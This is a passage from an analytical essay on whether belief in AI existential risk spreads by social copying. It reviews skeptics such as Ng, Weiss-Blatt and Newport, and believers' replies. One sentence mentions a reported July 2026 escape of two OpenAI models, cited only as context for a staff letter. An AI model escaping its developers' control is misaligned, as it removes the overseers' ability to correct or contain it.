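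Sempere acknowledges weaknesses in his essay. He was reacting to a worldview he met between 2016 and 2019, which perhaps nobody holds any more, and he worries that he may be rationalising a feeling of unease. Much of the essay is also about bad arguments rather than social influence. For example, he thinks some older arguments assumed a kind of AI unlike today's systems. He puts the probability of doom at about 10%, the same as the median answer in the latest AI Impacts survey, and his objection is to people who put it at 80% or more.

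### Money, praise and consistency

In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, his 2024 Halloween letter in The Batch, AI researcher Andrew Ng describes motives for warning about AI. He argues that companies training large models want regulations that would burden their competitors, and that some entrepreneurs talk about danger because it makes their technology sound valuable. He adds that warnings attract attention and that new rules create customers for businesses that help companies comply. Ng also says he has seen people make mild warnings, receive praise and become more alarmist. They may then continue because they want to stay consistent with their earlier statements.

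These are mostly claims about incentives. Someone who exaggerates for money may not believe the warning. Praise could encourage copying if people are praised for repeating their group's view, but Ng doesn't give an example. To test his observation, researchers could collect dated statements and check whether people whose first warnings attracted praise became more alarmed than people whose warnings nobody noticed. Both groups may have become more alarmed as AI improved, so the researchers would have to compare how much alarm grew in each.

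Incentives of this kind don't easily explain what people say when they have nothing to gain. Many researchers in the AI Impacts surveys gave a substantial chance that AI would lead to disaster, though none of them gained fame by saying so.

The computer scientist and author Cal Newport also doubts that money is the main motive. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he considers whether OpenAI took risks in its experiments to get impressive results before selling shares to the public. He allows that this may have mattered, but says conversations with sources connected to the AI companies have persuaded him that their staff are driven more by sincere commitment to futurist ideas. He and Ng may be right about different people. Both rely on private impressions that outsiders can't check, and neither explanation requires copying.

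Ng admits that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, and says he therefore prefers to argue about the merits of policies. He also discloses that he strongly supports open-source AI, which some proposed safety rules would restrict.

### Headlines, donors and a new field

In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* (2025), Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the media cover technology, blames what she calls a panic on news outlets that profit from frightening stories and on two movements that supply those stories, effective altruism and the rationality movement that grew up around LessWrong. She cites an analysis of British coverage in early 2023, in which only 13% of headlines were about positive uses of AI. A Guardian writer also reported that an article on worst-case scenarios had five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios. In Techdirt's *The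 AI Doomers’ Playbook*, she uses headlines about "psycho" chatbots as evidence of "out-of-control panic".

These figures show that frightening stories were common and popular, but not that readers believed them. Even if readers did, the stories would be an outside cause of that belief unless readers went on to persuade one another. According to the summary in Reletter's *AI PANIC*, Weiss-Blatt's own newsletter says that years of warnings about extinction failed to resonate with the public. If so, the panic can't have spread far beyond the people publishing it.

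Some of the journalists she interviewed thought the coverage had a basis in the technology. Matthew Hutson of The New Yorker said AI differs from earlier technologies because it could act on its own and develop unforeseen abilities. Karen Hao, then at the Wall Street Journal, said long-term worries are based on real short-term ones. Benj Edwards of Ars Technica pointed instead to films such as *Terminator*, which would be a cause outside the technology.

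Weiss-Blatt has better evidence of influence on the people who run AI companies. She quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and wrote in 2024 that its ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, credited Yudkowsky for his decision to work on general AI, and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI attended a CFAR workshop in 2015. But these men went on to build technology that Yudkowsky thinks nobody should build. They seem to have accepted some of his ideas and rejected others, which people who just copied him wouldn't do.

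Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, objects to a documentary that presented Yudkowsky's views as deserving the same weight as those of Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist. This is an argument about which experts the public should defer to. It is weaker against believers such as Hinton, whose credentials are as good as Li's.

She also emphasises money, saying that three wealthy donors are responsible for hundreds of organisations concerned with AI risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade to persuade elite institutions to take the risk seriously. The spending created a supply of people who went to work in AI companies, universities and government.

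In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and her co-authors study how this field maintains itself. They examine online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argue that people in these overlapping groups now form a single community with shared values and methods. Their paper opens with an imaginary computer science student interested in ethics who looks for like-minded people. She joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends her spare time reading safety research.

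The story begins with selection, because the student was looking for people like herself. She then read a book full of arguments, which she may or may not have judged carefully. Ahmed and her co-authors ask how the community develops, not why each member believes, and they don't argue that the community's claims must be false. Forums, grants and prizes exist in many fields, including those with sound conclusions, so finding them in AI safety is only weak evidence of copying.

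If donors had created researchers' interest in AI safety, money should usually have arrived before the research. *A genealogy of AI safety* compares grants with scientific attention and finds that they rarely arrived together. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, received about 37 times as much attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict, but funding for AI governance outpaced publications. The comparison leaves out what companies spend on their own researchers, and people can study interpretability without expecting a catastrophe.

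### Contagion, dread and the arrival of ChatGPT

In an essay that UnHerd published in February 2026, the writer asks how much excitement and fear about AI comes from "social contagion", and cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who called the phenomenon a "mass psychosis". The main evidence is that a post by the entrepreneur Matt Shumer received 70 million views and Mrinank Sharma's resignation post more than 13 million. But the writer also blames donors connected with effective altruism and companies that pay influencers up to $600,000 to promote AI products, and paid promotion is an outside cause rather than contagion.

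The view counts are also uncertain. Lichtenberg gives a far lower figure for Sharma's post than UnHerd does, but it covers only the first two days. If UnHerd's figure is right, Sharma's post got about twice as many views as Leike's, which would weaken the objection that views didn't grow as the public turned against data centres.

The essay does mention a survey in which people reported following others. IBM asked 2,000 of its customers why they had invested in AI, and most cited fear of missing out rather than expected productivity gains. This may be evidence of copying, but it concerns decisions to invest in AI rather than beliefs about its risks.

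In *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025), Valentine, who joined the rationality movement in 2011, describes a way dread might pass between people that resembles an availability cascade. Valentine suggests that some members of the movement carry pain from early childhood, which makes the world seem terrifying. When they tell one another how bad the situation is, each feels heard, and the group ends up "getting consensus on doom".

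Valentine's evidence is personal, and includes earlier scares that proved unfounded, such as the prediction that the air would be unbreathable by the 1970s, and common remarks in the movement, such as that saving for retirement is pointless. Valentine also remembers trying to explain humanity's biggest problems to a stranger at a retreat in about 2015. The stranger didn't follow all of it but offered a hug, and Valentine began to cry. Valentine now thinks the ideas were sensible but that there was distress underneath them.

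Valentine also worked on CFAR's workshops. Sempere doesn't name the co-founder he quotes, so these two insider accounts could come from the same person.

Valentine accepts that some of the concern about AI is justified, isn't sure the essay's theory is true at all, and admits that it might be hard to disprove. Valentine asks what evidence would distinguish the theory from other explanations and proposes that people reconsider in January 2028 if AI hasn't changed much. One reader replied that most people he knows with short timelines expect the critical period to be 2032 to 2037, so an uneventful 2028 wouldn't surprise them. A quicker test would be whether believers become more worried whatever happens. None of the concerned participants in the eight-week debate did, though they were talking to skeptics as well as to each other.

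Newport gives a historical explanation in an earlier essay, *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* (2025). He argues that rationalists spent years asking what would happen *if* superintelligence existed, and that after ChatGPT appeared, many began to ask what would happen *when* it existed, because they were eager to see their warnings confirmed. He says that people in some AI safety circles now treat superintelligence as "an article of faith". On this account, an outside event and people's attachment to their earlier work are enough to explain the change without copying.

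Newport qualifies the idea with "as best I can tell", and the dates don't fit the most prominent believers. Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity" seven months before ChatGPT appeared, and the respondents from MIRI already gave very high estimates in Bensinger's 2021 survey, so they can't have regarded powerful AI as merely hypothetical at the time. Other people may have changed their minds after ChatGPT, as Newport says, but he gives no figures.

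### The kinds of evidence in each account

The table shows what evidence of copying each account contains. "Measured" means the author compares figures that would differ depending on whether people copied the belief or came to it in another way. "Anecdotal" means the author gives an example, a quotation or a personal impression. "Absent" means the author offers no evidence of that kind.

| Account | Wording | Figures | Timing | Argument quality | Self-report |
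|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sempere | Absent | Absent | Anecdotal | Anecdotal | Anecdotal |
| Ng in The Batch | Absent | Absent | Anecdotal | Absent | Absent |
| Weiss-Blatt | Anecdotal | Absent | Anecdotal | Absent | Anecdotal |
| Ahmed and co-authors | Absent | Absent | Anecdotal | Absent | Absent |
| Valentine | Anecdotal | Absent | Absent | Absent | Anecdotal |
| UnHerd | Absent | Absent | Anecdotal | Absent | Absent |
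| Newport | Absent | Absent | Anecdotal | Anecdotal | Absent |

None of the accounts contains measured evidence of copying. Weiss-Blatt and UnHerd give numbers for headlines, readers, views and money, but not for beliefs. The row for Ahmed and her co-authors is based on the claims in their abstract and introduction, where the imaginary student is the only example of how someone joins.

Some marks were close calls. Sempere mentions meeting someone who put the chance of doom by 2070 at 96%, but one person's estimate can't show that estimates cluster. He is marked "anecdotal" for argument quality because of his impression that isolated people accept right and wrong ideas alike. Newport gets the same mark because he says believers respond to inconvenient facts with dismissal or anger. Weiss-Blatt's mark for self-report is based on what Legg said about Yudkowsky, and Valentine's is based on the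 memory of the retreat.

The evidence on wording is weak even for anecdotal evidence. An essay from the Social Science Research Council finds that stories about an AI apocalypse follow the pattern of religious prophecy: a corrupt present, a warning, a time of suffering and a threat to human survival. But most warnings about a pandemic or an asteroid would also follow much of this pattern, so two writers could easily arrive at it independently.

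### How believers reply

Believers have objected to this kind of explanation for years. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answered a critic who had drawn on psychology and past mistakes. It argued that studying only human psychology teaches people little about the outside world. Many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. This is a good reply to someone who says AI is safe because believers are irrational, but it doesn't show how the belief spread.

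Other replies dispute the skeptics' evidence. Newport quotes Yudkowsky saying that he had told "Johnny-come-lately kids" to get off his lawn, and takes this to mean that only the original believers may join the discussion. A safety researcher named Steven replied under Newport's essay that Yudkowsky was talking about people who know only language models and assume that superintelligence is impossible if language models can't reach it. On this reading, Yudkowsky was making an argument about technology, not claiming seniority.

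Believers can also point to people outside these communities who changed their minds, most famously Hinton and Bengio. Lichtenberg adds two recent examples. In July 2026, after the reported escape of the two OpenAI models, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. In September, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days of Coxon's resignation post.

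The letter is some evidence that people responded to events, but many signatories worked alongside believers, and some may have signed because famous colleagues did. Cruz was further removed from the community. But two days is a short time to examine the arguments, so he may have deferred to Coxon and the Anthropic researchers who supported him.

People have had new evidence to consider. A reader who disagreed with Newport's 2026 essay said that AI systems scored below 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, early in the year and had solved it by September. This is only partly right, because the best system scored 99.9% with the help of features designed by its maker but 62.7% under the standard conditions, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. The improvement was still very large, and someone who became more worried because of it would be responding to evidence.

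Some people inside the movement agree with part of the criticism. In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), people who work on AI safety said the movement's mistakes included insularity and a lack of independent thought. Garfinkel had a similar worry about deference to Yudkowsky.

### Disbelief can be copied too

The same kinds of explanation can apply to people who aren't worried about AI. Jan Kulveit, who takes the danger seriously, tries applying them to successionists, who think it would be acceptable or even good for AI to replace humanity. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), he argues that their view spreads because it relieves an uncomfortable tension. People who build AI want to be heroes and want the future to be good, and successionism lets them believe they can have both even if humans disappear.

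Readers of *The Memetics of AI Successionism* objected that one could explain fear of AI in the same way. One cited the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that believers enjoy feeling that they have secret, important knowledge. Another complained that people usually study how ideas spread to find a scientific reason why their opponents are wrong, and so don't make predictions that could fail. Kulveit agreed that the set of ideas around AI doom is also "somewhat strange", but defended his choice of subject by saying that almost no philosophers endorse successionism and that its arguments contain clear mistakes. His explanation therefore depends on first judging the arguments, as Newport's does.

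Disbelief is harder to study than belief because many people have never considered AI risk. Someone who has never heard the case for it hasn't copied her lack of worry from anyone, so researchers would need to study people who have heard the case and rejected it.

Colleagues may also influence those people. Academics long dismissed AI safety as a fringe subject, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. A doctoral student among such academics could reject the idea of AI risk as unthinkingly as Anders accepted it. Field found a link between skepticism and unfamiliarity with instrumental convergence, but that link doesn't show that skeptics copied their colleagues.

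Skeptics also share wording. Ng, Newport, Weiss-Blatt and the UnHerd writer all compare the feared disasters to science fiction. If 60% of skeptics would make this comparison on their own, finding it in another skeptic's essay favours copying by at most 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7 to 1.

The skeptics' accounts share evidence too. The UnHerd writer credits Weiss-Blatt for an estimate that donors had given $500 million to AI safety by 2023. Citing her is legitimate, but a reader who treated the two writers as independent sources for that figure would count it twice.

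At least one skeptical reader seems to look to Newport for guidance. The reader thanked him in a comment for his 2026 essay and said that whenever something wild happens in AI, "I catch myself thinking again and again" about what Newport will make of it. This commenter may judge Newport's reasons carefully, so the remark is no more proof of copying than similar remarks by Yudkowsky's readers. Nobody seems to have asked a large group of skeptics whom they defer to, as Clarke did with forum users on AI timelines.

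Checking only one side for copying can badly distort the count of independent opinions. Suppose a university department has 10 people who believe in AI risk and 40 who don't. Nine of the believers copied the tenth, so together they count as one independent opinion. Of the skeptics, 38 copied the head of department and one reached her own view, so the 40 count as two. Someone who checked only the believers for copying would count 40 independent skeptics to one independent believer, when the correct ratio is 2 to 1.
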